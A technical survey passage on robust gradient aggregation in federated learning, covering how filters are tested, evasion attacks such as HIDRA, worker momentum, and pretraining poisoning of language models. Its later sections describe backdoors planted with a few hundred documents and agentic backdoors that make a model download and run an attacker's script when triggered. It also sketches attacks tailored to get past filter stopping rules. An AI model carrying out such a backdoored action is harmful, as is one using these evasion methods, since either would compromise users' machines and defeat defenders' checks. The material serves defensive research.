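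The evaluation did not adapt HIDRA to RandEigen, although its threat model allows an attacker who knows the aggregator. Such an attacker would place the corrupted vectors about as far out along the leading direction as ordinary honest ones, rather than aiming at a threshold. Random deletion would then treat both groups alike, and the attacker would repeat this at every training step. No one seems to have published such an attack on RandEigen yet, so the 93.4 per cent shows only that RandEigen withstands an attack built for a different defence.

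RandEigen did about as well as the block-wise filters against older attacks. Backdoor and targeted attacks on the image classifiers succeeded in 3 to 14 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 100 per cent under plain averaging. Lee and colleagues saw similar protection up to a corrupted fraction of 0.33, four times the largest fraction their theory covers. At higher fractions, either accuracy dropped sharply or the attacks succeeded as often as they did without a defence.

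They also tested data poisoning in centralised training on the digits. The success rate of the attack from Geiping's *Witches' Brew* fell from 87 to 4.2 per cent, and that of an attack on one subgroup of the data fell from 93 to 3.1 per cent. In both cases the poisoned examples were easy to find because their gradients were far from the clean ones.

Each step took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds on the image tasks, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the block-wise methods. On the language task, each step took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, which is as hard to explain as the block-wise times for BERT. Even with 20 clients instead of 100, projecting all of BERT's parameters takes about 150 times as much arithmetic as projecting the image classifier's. Perhaps the experiment aggregated only part of the model.

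Allouah and colleagues tested CAF in a different setting, where every worker adds random noise to its vector to keep its data private. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that this noise calls for a bound in terms of ‖Σ‖, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. The test used a digit classifier with 431,080 parameters and 15 workers, 5 of them corrupted. When the corrupted workers trained on wrong labels, CAF reached about 90 per cent accuracy, almost the same as with no attacker. Of the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the best reached just above 50 per cent. These attacks, too, were standard ones, not designed to defeat CAF.

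### RandEigen used to erase watermarks

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, tested whether a server could use RandEigen to remove the evidence left by watermarked training text, a use its designers had not planned. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in text written by a language model. If another model trains on that text, the pattern shows up faintly in its predictions, so the text's owner can prove that someone used it. In the experiments, 2 to 9 of 30 clients trained on watermarked text, and the server tried to remove the evidence by treating those clients as outliers.

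Under plain averaging, a test on a model with 410 million parameters detected the watermark with a p-value (the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance) as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁴. With RandEigen, the p-value was 0.28, so the test no longer detected the watermark. The model's loss on held-out text rose by at most 0.34 per cent.

The study also recorded which clients RandEigen removed:

| Share of clients with watermarks | Watermarking clients that stayed in | Removed clients that were clean |
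|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 3.5% | 48.2% |
| 16.6% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| 30.0% | 9.9% | 50.1% |

In every case, about half of the removed clients were clean. This agrees with the calculation for plain distances, in which the filter removes one ordinary vector for each outlier. When the clean clients also trained on machine-written text and the watermark was switched off, nothing distinguished the two groups. RandEigen still removed about 40 per cent of the watermarking clients, and 93 per cent of the clients it removed were clean. These rates suggest that it removed more than a third of all clients although there were no outliers, about the same share that a single round of deletions would remove from Gaussian data.

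The watermarking clients followed the protocol, but their updates differed because their text came from a different source. A filter with a threshold has the same problem with unusual honest clients. Removing the watermarking clients hardly worsened the loss here, since the clean clients all held similar data and were interchangeable.

Huang and colleagues calculated these rates for each layer of the model, with a different set of clients removed in each, and then averaged them. A filter that decides separately for each layer is a block-wise filter with large blocks. The projection makes it possible to run RandEigen on whole vectors, but running it layer by layer brings back the separate places where an attacker can hide a shift.

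## Testing whether an implementation keeps its guarantee

A tester with access to an aggregator's code can check a claimed bound by running the code on vectors whose honest average is known and recording the largest bias that any attempted attack causes. This test can refute the bound but not prove it, because it covers only the attacks and data tried.

### A test on synthetic vectors

The test holds the corrupted fraction ε and the honest spectral norm ‖Σ‖ fixed, and raises the number of coordinates d. For ε = 0.1:

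1. Draw 0.9n Gaussian vectors of d coordinates, with n = 10d. Subtract their average, then multiply each vector by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. The honest average is now exactly zero, and the honest variance is exactly 1 in every direction.
2. Draw d random signs and divide them by √d, which gives a direction of length 1. Place the other 0.1n vectors at distance r along it.
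3. Run the aggregator. The length of its output is the bias, since the honest average is zero. Repeat for values of r from 1 to 10√d, about 5 per cent apart, and keep the largest bias.
4. Do this for d = 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400, and plot the largest bias against d with both axes logarithmic.

If the bias grows like a power of d, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is that power. A slope near 0 supports a dimension-independent bound, and a slope near 1/2 shows that the implementation has lost it. These are the calculated values for a filter with threshold √20:

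| Aggregator | d = 100 | d = 400 | d = 1,600 | d = 6,400 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on whole vectors | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Filter on blocks of 100 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1/2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11 | 1/2 |

With plain averaging, the bias keeps rising with r as far as the tester goes, because no bound exists.

The largest run, at d = 6,400, uses 64,000 vectors and 1.6 gigabytes. With blocks of 1,000 coordinates, the tester would see only the start of the trend at that size, so the tester should shrink the blocks to 100. A random projection's dimension should shrink too. If RandEigen allows an error of 0.3 instead of 0.1 in the projected lengths, its projected dimension at d = 6,400 falls from 876 to 97. In both cases, the line may stay flat until d passes the block size or the projected dimension.

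A second plot, with d fixed and ε varied, checks the bound's dependence on ε. For the filter on whole vectors, the bias should rise from 0.19 at ε = 0.01 to 0.96 at ε = 0.2, a slope of about 1/2 on log-log axes. If the bound is supposed to hold for any data with bounded variance, the tester should also add a few distant honest vectors. A filter that deletes everything beyond a Gaussian's tails can pass on Gaussian data but fail when these vectors are included.

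### False readings from too few vectors

A tester who raises d but leaves n fixed will measure a slope near 1/2 even for a sound filter. One reason is that too few vectors inflate the spectral norm of the honest sample covariance, ‖Σ‖. With 100 vectors and a threshold that follows this norm, the largest undetected shift for an unsplit filter is 7.7 at 10,000 coordinates and 41 at 320,000, a slope of 0.48. Dividing each shift by the √‖Σ‖ of its own honest sample gives 0.70 and 0.71, which brings the slope close to zero.

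The other reason is sampling error. Anderson and Phillips measured error from the mean of the underlying distribution. With 500 vectors and no attack, that error grew roughly like √d. The tester should instead measure from the average of the honest vectors drawn.

Subtracting the error of the honest sample's average from the estimator's error, as Diakonikolas and colleagues did in their plots, can understate the bias an attacker causes. In many dimensions, the attacker's shift is nearly perpendicular to the sampling error, so their squares add. For example, the error of Anderson and Phillips's corrected filter was 1.07, within 0.02 of the honest vectors' own error of 1.05, but that gap is compatible with a bias of √(1.07² − 1.05²) ≈ 0.2. Diakonikolas and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using 10d/ε² vectors, or 1,000 per coordinate at ε = 0.1, which reduced the sampling error to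 about 0.03.

### Fitting the attack to the stopping rule

The search over distances in step 3 matters as much as the number of vectors. If the tester placed the corrupted vectors only at distance √d, as in the running example, they would raise the variance in each block of 100 to 9.9. This is well above the threshold of 4.5, so every block's filter would remove the corrupted segments. The bias would be close to zero at every d, and a filter that allows a bias of 5.0 at d = 6,400 would appear to pass.

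Published evaluations have made this mistake on a larger scale. The block-wise filters of Zhu and colleagues withstood six existing attacks but failed against HIDRA, which uses the filter's threshold to choose how far to shift its gradients. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) lists "naive attacks" among the common pitfalls of evaluation and recommends testing each defence against both the strongest published attacks and one designed for that defence. A fitted attack can also change gradients indirectly, through the training data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) presents a data-poisoning attack that mislabels training examples. More mislabelled data produce a longer and more harmful update, so the attacker uses as much as the aggregator will accept.

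What counts as a fitted attack depends on why the aggregator stops:

- If it stops below a variance threshold, the corrupted vectors should keep the variance just under it, separately in every block if there are blocks.
- If it stops after a fixed number of rounds or removals, the attacker can use decoys to exhaust that number and keep the main group out of sight until then.
- If it stops when the leading variance settles, as Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen to do, the attacker can try two groups along perpendicular directions. Once the filter has removed the first group, the second should produce the same leading variance, so that the variance appears to have settled.

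The last attack is only a candidate, since no attack fitted to RandEigen seems to have been published. Random deletions would usually spoil the match at RandEigen's tolerance of one part in 100,000, but loosening the tolerance makes the attack easier. The tester should read the stopping rule from the code, because it may differ from the rule in the published pseudocode.

### Measurements on real gradients

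The synthetic vectors vary equally in every direction, which makes splitting and projecting look as costly as they can be. Real gradients may be kinder. To find out, the tester should take clean batches early, midway and late in training, each as large as the batches the server will aggregate, and record:

- the spectral norm ‖Σ‖, which sets the scale of the bound;
- the effective rank, which determines how much a projection weakens the filter;
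- the spectral norm of each block, whose sum divided by ‖Σ‖ is the square of the splitting penalty;
- the length of the honest average, because a bias longer than this can reverse a training step.

The matrices of inner products between the vectors supply the first three.

The effective rank of n vectors cannot exceed n − 1, so a high measured value may reflect only the batch size. For data with equal variance in all 10,000 coordinate directions and no correlation between them, 100 vectors give an effective rank of about 83, and 200 vectors give about 154. If doubling the batch nearly doubles the measured value, the true value is probably much higher.

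The tester can then replace a share of the recorded gradients with fitted corrupted vectors and, because the honest average is known, measure the bias directly. Choudhary and colleagues measured HIDRA's bias this way and got much the same result in every training round they sampled.

### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

Most evaluations report the accuracy of the finished model, but the same bias can affect accuracy very differently from one task to another. In the HIDRA experiments, the classifiers for digits and clothing had the same number of parameters and the same thresholds, so the predicted bias was equal. Corrupting 5 per cent of clients ruined the clothing classifier, while the digit classifier's accuracy fell most steeply above 10 per cent. An evaluation that used only the digits would have made the aggregator look safer at 5 per cent corruption.

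Accuracy also may not reveal the damage. A successful backdoor leaves it almost unchanged, and a model that gets one class in a hundred completely wrong may lose only one percentage point. *Decoding FL Defenses* therefore recommends reporting results for each client and each class. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to judging an attack by its success in the last round, because success can fluctuate during training. They recommend reporting how stable that success is and how much the attack reduces ordinary accuracy.

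Every report should include accuracy without an attack, because some aggregators lower accuracy on their own, and readers could otherwise blame the attacker for the loss. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregators on small colour photographs held by 1,000 clients with differing data. Without an attack, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6 per cent accuracy and the coordinate-wise median reached 84.2 per cent, but Krum reached only 46.9 per cent.

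Tests should measure running time and memory both with and without an attack, because a filter may finish after one round on clean data but need dozens when it has to remove corrupted vectors one at a time. Methods with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in speed. On 500 vectors of 500 coordinates, Anderson and Phillips's corrected filter took 0.2 seconds, a method based on gradient descent took 82 seconds, and one based on semidefinite programming took almost 20 minutes. Neither slower method had a smaller error than the filter.

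Every test should be repeated with several random seeds. Over five runs, the error of Anderson and Phillips's uncorrected filter had a standard deviation of 3.6, compared with 0.02 for the corrected one. The largest bias matters as well as the average, particularly for RandEigen, whose claimed bound holds only on average. Even 30 runs without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

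### Which corrupted fraction is realistic

Many experiments corrupt 20 per cent of clients or more. Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an attacker with 25 per cent of the clients of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, would control 250 million phones, since it had about a billion installations. They considered far smaller shares practical for such systems, and tested plain averaging with 0.1 per cent of clients corrupted when the attacker poisons data and 0.01 per cent when the attacker writes the updates directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

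| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Written updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Colour photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They call plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, which is generous when corrupting one client in 10,000 can lower accuracy by ten points. They make a stronger case for simple defences. With 1 per cent of clients corrupted, robust aggregators lost less than one point in most settings, and capping the length of each update protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. These tests predate HIDRA, so they don't show how much damage an attack tailored to a block-wise filter could do with 1 per cent of clients corrupted.

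Chen and colleagues also regard attacker shares of 20 to 50 per cent as impractical, and add that attackers cannot choose when the server selects their clients. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99 per cent chance that at least four of them are picked. Experiments that place a fixed share of attackers in every round therefore overstate what most attackers can do.

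Random selection can also produce rounds with a larger corrupted share than the population has. If 5 per cent of a large population is corrupted and the server picks 10 clients per round, two or more of them are corrupted in about one round in twelve. A guarantee for ε = 0.1 doesn't cover those rounds. With 100 clients per round, the corrupted share exceeds 10 per cent in only about one round in 90. The server should set ε according to the share that may occur in a single round rather than the share in the population.

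A federation of banks or hospitals may have only ten members, so one compromised member is already 10 per cent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks on such federations unlikely, because members are bound by contract and have professionals maintain their software. A reasonable set of test values is 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, with 20 per cent included mainly as a stress test and for comparison with earlier results. At 0.1 per cent and 100 clients per round, about nine rounds in ten contain no corrupted vector, so the test should draw the number of corrupted vectors at random each round.

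### What the benchmark libraries cover

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library that suits the synthetic test well, because its aggregators and attacks run on plain arrays without a training program. One of its examples has three honest vectors, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and one corrupted vector, the negative of their average. The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) and the honest average is (4, 5, 6), so the bias is 2.6, or 0.61 · √‖Σ‖.

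Two of the library's attacks, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM, already search for the strength that moves the output farthest from the honest average. Opt-ALIE is a version of Little is Enough, the attack in the running example, so it matches step 2 of the synthetic test when all signs are positive. The preset range it searches has to include small values, because the most harmful shift for an unsplit filter at d = 6,400 is only 0.08 standard deviations per coordinate.

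Opt-IPM sends a multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed, so it does nothing on synthetic data whose honest average is zero. On a single block of real gradients, it can find the same vectors as HIDRA. If the honest average differs in length from block to block, the tester has to search for the multiple separately in each block, because no single multiple fits them all.

The 2025 description of ByzFL includes the threshold-free filter CAF, but neither RandEigen nor HIDRA. ByzFL's main score is the lowest result over all the attacks tried, which is a sensible way to avoid rewarding a defence that stops only some of them. However, the result for each attack is the highest accuracy reached at any time during training, so a model that learns well and then collapses keeps its good score.

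*FedSecurity* (2023) is an older library that also covers federated training of language models. Chen and colleagues built another library, TFLlib, to test attacks on image, text and tabular data under practical conditions, but their study aggregates with plain averaging. They also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and listed a robust aggregator for only three, in each case Krum, sometimes with Bulyan. The survey lists no security guarantee for FedML, although that platform includes FedSecurity's code.

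## Damage that a bounded bias still permits

The guarantees described so far limit the bias in a single averaging step. Training repeats that step thousands of times, and an attacker who stays within the limit can bias the average in the same direction every time.

### Where a constant bias takes the model

Consider a model with one parameter w and the loss (μ/2) · (w − w*)². The best value is w*, and the curvature μ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of it. The honest gradient is μ(w − w*). If an attacker adds a constant bias b, the aggregator returns

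μ(w − w*) + b

Training settles where this is zero, at w = w* − b/μ, so the bias raises the final loss by b²/(2μ). In the running example, a filter with a threshold of √20 allows a bias of 0.63. If the curvature is 1, this bias moves the parameter by 0.63 and adds 0.2 to the loss, but if the curvature is 0.01, it moves the parameter by 63 and adds 20. Smaller steps reduce the effect of sampling noise but don't change where training settles. With many parameters, the attacker does the most harm by pushing along the direction in which the loss curves least.

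Losses with many valleys have a similar limit. Suppose the bias never exceeds b and the step size η is small compared with how fast the gradient changes. Ignoring sampling noise, each step then satisfies

new loss ≤ old loss − (η/2) · ‖gradient‖² + (η/2) · b²

so the loss keeps falling as long as the honest gradient is longer than b. Adding up T steps gives

average of ‖gradient‖² ≤ 2 · (initial loss − lowest loss)/(ηT) + b²

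Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) proves a version that includes sampling noise, where training reaches only a neighbourhood of size on the order of b². *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) finds the same kind of limit under weaker assumptions.

For a strong aggregator, the squared bias b² is at most of order ε · ‖Σ‖. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere, the extra loss is at most of order ε · ‖Σ‖/μ. For coordinate-wise rules, the bias bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the effective rank, so the loss bound is larger by a factor of the effective rank, because the loss depends on the square of the bias. The result is weaker for neural networks, since a small gradient does not imply a good model. El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited this against rules that converge but leave the attacker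 a margin of order √d.

### Pushes too small to see in one round

Over many rounds, shifts in a constant direction add up while sampling errors partly cancel, so the total shift eventually exceeds the total sampling error. This happens even if each shift is smaller than the honest average's usual variation from round to round, which makes it hard to notice in any single round. If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, the honest gradients do little to correct the resulting drift.

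In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) built an attack from small shifts of this kind. The attacker does not need to see the honest clients' vectors. With 20 per cent of the workers corrupted, the attack cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 50 per cent, and none of the defences of the time detected it.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a better aggregator cannot solve this problem if it looks only at the current round. A simplified argument extends the earlier lower bound for a single average to a whole training run. Take a model with one parameter and compare two situations:

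- Under attack, every honest worker sends μw, so the best parameter is 0. The corrupted workers send μw + σ/√ε.
- Without an attack, the gradients are noisy. Each worker sends μw most of the time and μw + σ/√ε with probability ε. The average gradient is μw + √ε · σ, so the best parameter is −√ε · σ/μ.

Apart from small fluctuations in the number of unusual values, the server receives the same set of numbers in both situations in every round. Training therefore ends at the same place, which must be at least √ε · σ/(2μ) from one of the two best values. The extra loss there is at least εσ²/(8μ), and more rounds do not reduce it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, εσ²/μ. In one dimension σ² is the spectral norm, so a strong aggregator matches the best memoryless method on such problems, up to a constant.

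The theorem covers every training method whose result stays the same if someone reshuffles the workers' names each round. This includes plain gradient descent with any of the filters described so far. A server that tracks names could distinguish the two situations, because under attack the same workers send the unusual values every round.

The paper describes the result as eventual divergence, but it proves something weaker. For a fixed curvature, the guaranteed error is fixed, and it grows without limit only as the curvature approaches zero. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) describes the result more cautiously, as a limitation of memoryless methods that doesn't make them fail on every problem. The theorem also requires at least 4(1 + log t) corrupted workers after t rounds, so it covers about 54 rounds with 20 corrupted workers and more than 10 billion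 with 100. An attack may still work for longer than the theorem covers.

### Averaging each worker over time

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is worker momentum. Each worker i keeps a running average mᵢ of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last 10 rounds, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. Averaging partly cancels independent noise, which reduces the honest variance to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value. A constant push does not cancel, so it stands out more. The next table applies this to the running example, assuming the honest average gradient changes slowly.

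| β | Honest standard deviation | Largest undetected shift, threshold lowered to match | Largest undetected shift, threshold left at √20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.045 | 0.70 |

Momentum helps only if the server lowers its threshold to match the reduced variance of the honest vectors. If the threshold stays the same, the attacker can add slightly more variance without exceeding it, because the honest vectors contribute less.

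A long average also contains gradients from parameters that the model has since left behind, so training has to take smaller steps. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore reduce 1 − β and the step size together as the planned number of rounds T increases. The error floor then disappears, and the average squared gradient falls like

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + ε) )

where σ² is now the total variance of one worker's gradient. With 100 workers and ε = 0.1, the sum in brackets is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without an attacker. Leaving constants aside, reaching the same accuracy takes 11 times as many rounds.

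This guarantee requires only that the aggregator's squared bias be at most cε times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, where c is a constant. That expected squared distance is twice the total variance, so the permitted bias can grow like √d. Karimireddy and colleagues meet the requirement with centred clipping. The method starts from the previous round's output, caps the length of each vector's difference from that point at τ, and adds the average of the capped differences. Their proof gives c = 4,000, which they did not try to optimise. If τ is shorter than every difference, repeated clipping settles at the geometric median, which was off by 11 in the running example.

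The tests trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 5 were corrupted in most attacks and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every aggregator. Under the Little is Enough attack, centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy reached without an attack. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presented an attack on this combination. The server broadcasts the combined momentum, so the attacker knows the point around which the server will clip and can choose a perturbation relative to that point.

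Worker momentum was still standard in new methods in 2026. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) tested a version with two layers of averaging when 8 of 20 workers were corrupted, and reported fast convergence without the large fluctuations of an earlier method. Malinovsky and colleagues combined robustly averaged worker momentum with Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update matrix so that all its directions have about equal strength.

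Neither version solves the problem of clients with different data. Averaging over time removes a client's random noise but keeps any lasting difference from the others. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) warns that the momentum vectors of clients with different data drift apart, which can break robust aggregation. A corrupted client that always pushes in the same direction then looks like an honest client with unusual data, and the server cannot tell which it is from its records. The bound of Malinovsky and colleagues therefore has an error floor that depends on how much the honest clients differ.

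*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes the mimic attack, which exploits differences between honest clients' data. The corrupted clients copy one honest client's vector, which gives that client's data too much weight. Examining one vector at a time cannot expose the attack, because each copy is a real gradient. The paper's defence averages small random groups of vectors before applying a robust rule, and combines this with worker momentum.

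Momentum also helps only when clients take part in more than one round. The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every algorithm if different workers can be corrupt in each round, so the server must recognise its clients. On a network of phones, most clients may be absent from any round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) includes older momentum vectors from absent clients so that honest clients remain in the majority, but this doesn't help with a client that appears only once. Worker momentum also can't protect centralised training that uses each document once, because a document has no earlier gradients to average.

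### Backdoors in directions that clean data leave alone

A backdoor can succeed with very little bias because clean data may produce no gradient that opposes it. Suppose a linear classifier has one input feature, the trigger, that is zero in every clean example. The gradient for that feature's weight is the prediction error multiplied by the feature's value, so it is zero in every honest vector. The honest loss therefore has no curvature along this weight, so the displacement b/μ has no limit.

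With a step size of 0.1, a bias of 0.005 changes the weight by 0.0005 per step. After 10,000 steps the weight is 5, enough to turn an even prediction into one with 99 per cent confidence whenever the trigger is present. The loss on clean data does not change. At ε = 0.1, the corrupted vectors need to lie only 0.05 out along this coordinate to produce this bias. They raise the variance there to about 0.0002, far too little for a filter with a threshold of 4.5 to remove them.

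In a real network, ordinary inputs and triggers share parameters, so honest gradients partly counteract the backdoor. If the attacker can supply only training examples, the gradients from those examples also shrink as the model learns the backdoor. Even so, Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors in digit and photograph classifiers without reducing their accuracy.

### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

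Language models learn from text on the public web, where an attacker can publish documents but cannot write gradients. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such documents are needed to create a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

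Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

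The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for the 600-million-parameter model, about 22 times as much. Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They also gave similar results for fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples still mattered most when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

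An aggregator processes one batch at a time, so the ε in a bound proportional to √ε is the corrupted share of that batch. Most batches contain no poisoned document, but if one document in a batch of 1,000 is poisoned, ε is 0.001 for that batch, regardless of how much other text the model is trained on. The bound can look more reassuring than it is if ε is computed over all the training text. It is then √22, or 4.7, times tighter for the largest model than for the smallest, yet these results show that the attack worked equally well on both. Adding clean text adds clean steps between the poisoned ones, but does not tighten the bound on any poisoned step. The clean steps undo the attack only to the extent that their gradients oppose it.

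Corrupted vectors can also lie farther from the mean without being filtered when they are rare. In a batch of 1,000 with ample honest data, a filter with a threshold of √20 · ‖Σ‖ starts to act on a single vector only when it lies more than about 59 standard deviations out along the leading direction. A vector at that distance moves the average by 0.059 standard deviations, and the filter guarantees only that this shift stays small. Over 250 such steps, the shifts could add up to almost 15 standard deviations before multiplying by the step size.

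Souly and colleagues did not test a robust aggregator or report how far the poisoned gradients lay from the clean ones, so their study does not show that a filter would fail. The random tokens might make the poisoned documents easy to find. If the vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, a model's average loss on random tokens is at least ln(200,000) ≈ 12 per token, far above the loss on ordinary text, and a high loss often comes with a large gradient. However, a filter would need a separate gradient for every document, and for 13 billion parameters and 1,000 documents, these would fill 52 terabytes at four bytes per number.

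The study also left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with models that run commands on a user's computer. Their poisoned documents looked like commit messages, manuals and forum answers, and stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a script from the attacker's address. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then post-trained it on clean data.

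At 0.1 per cent, with file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 92.7 per cent of prompts in the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. The backdoor counted as working on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within one point of those of clean models.

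In a single run at 4 billion parameters, with a rare string as the trigger, the success rate fell from 20 per cent with the full set of documents to 1.4 per cent with 2,500, even though 2,500 is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A near-constant number of documents may be enough to plant a simple behaviour, but the evidence does not show that so few can plant a harmful action that survives post-training.

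### Whether poisoned gradients stand out

Many known attacks do produce unusual gradients. Lee and colleagues plotted gradients from randomly chosen training steps under three attacks on image classifiers and one on a language model. The poisoned gradients lay far outside the clean ones along the two leading directions. This fits RandEigen's success against the backdoor and data-poisoning attacks in its tests.

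Apart from HIDRA, however, the attacks in those tests were not designed to evade a strong aggregator. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might bias each step only slightly and still succeed, and they exclude such attacks from the scope of their defence. They also note that an attacker can always place corrupted vectors so close to the clean ones that no statistical test can separate them.

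Recent work on federated learning describes several attacks designed to make malicious updates resemble honest ones. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) discusses Min-Max and Min-Sum, which limit how far the malicious vectors lie from the honest ones, and concludes that malicious updates "need not be obvious outliers". *EnCAgg* (2026) describes an attack that matches honest vectors in distance, direction and length, and another that aligns its changes with the honest direction.

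Such checks are easier to pass than a filter, which removed the corrupted vectors in the running example even though their lengths and distances were ordinary. An attack that also keeps the variance ordinary in every direction can cause only a small bias per step, so it has to rely on many steps or on a direction that clean data do not affect. The documents written by Hu and colleagues are candidates for such an attack because they contain ordinary prose and need not produce extreme losses. No published study seems to have recorded the gradients of similar documents during pretraining and run a strong aggregator on them.
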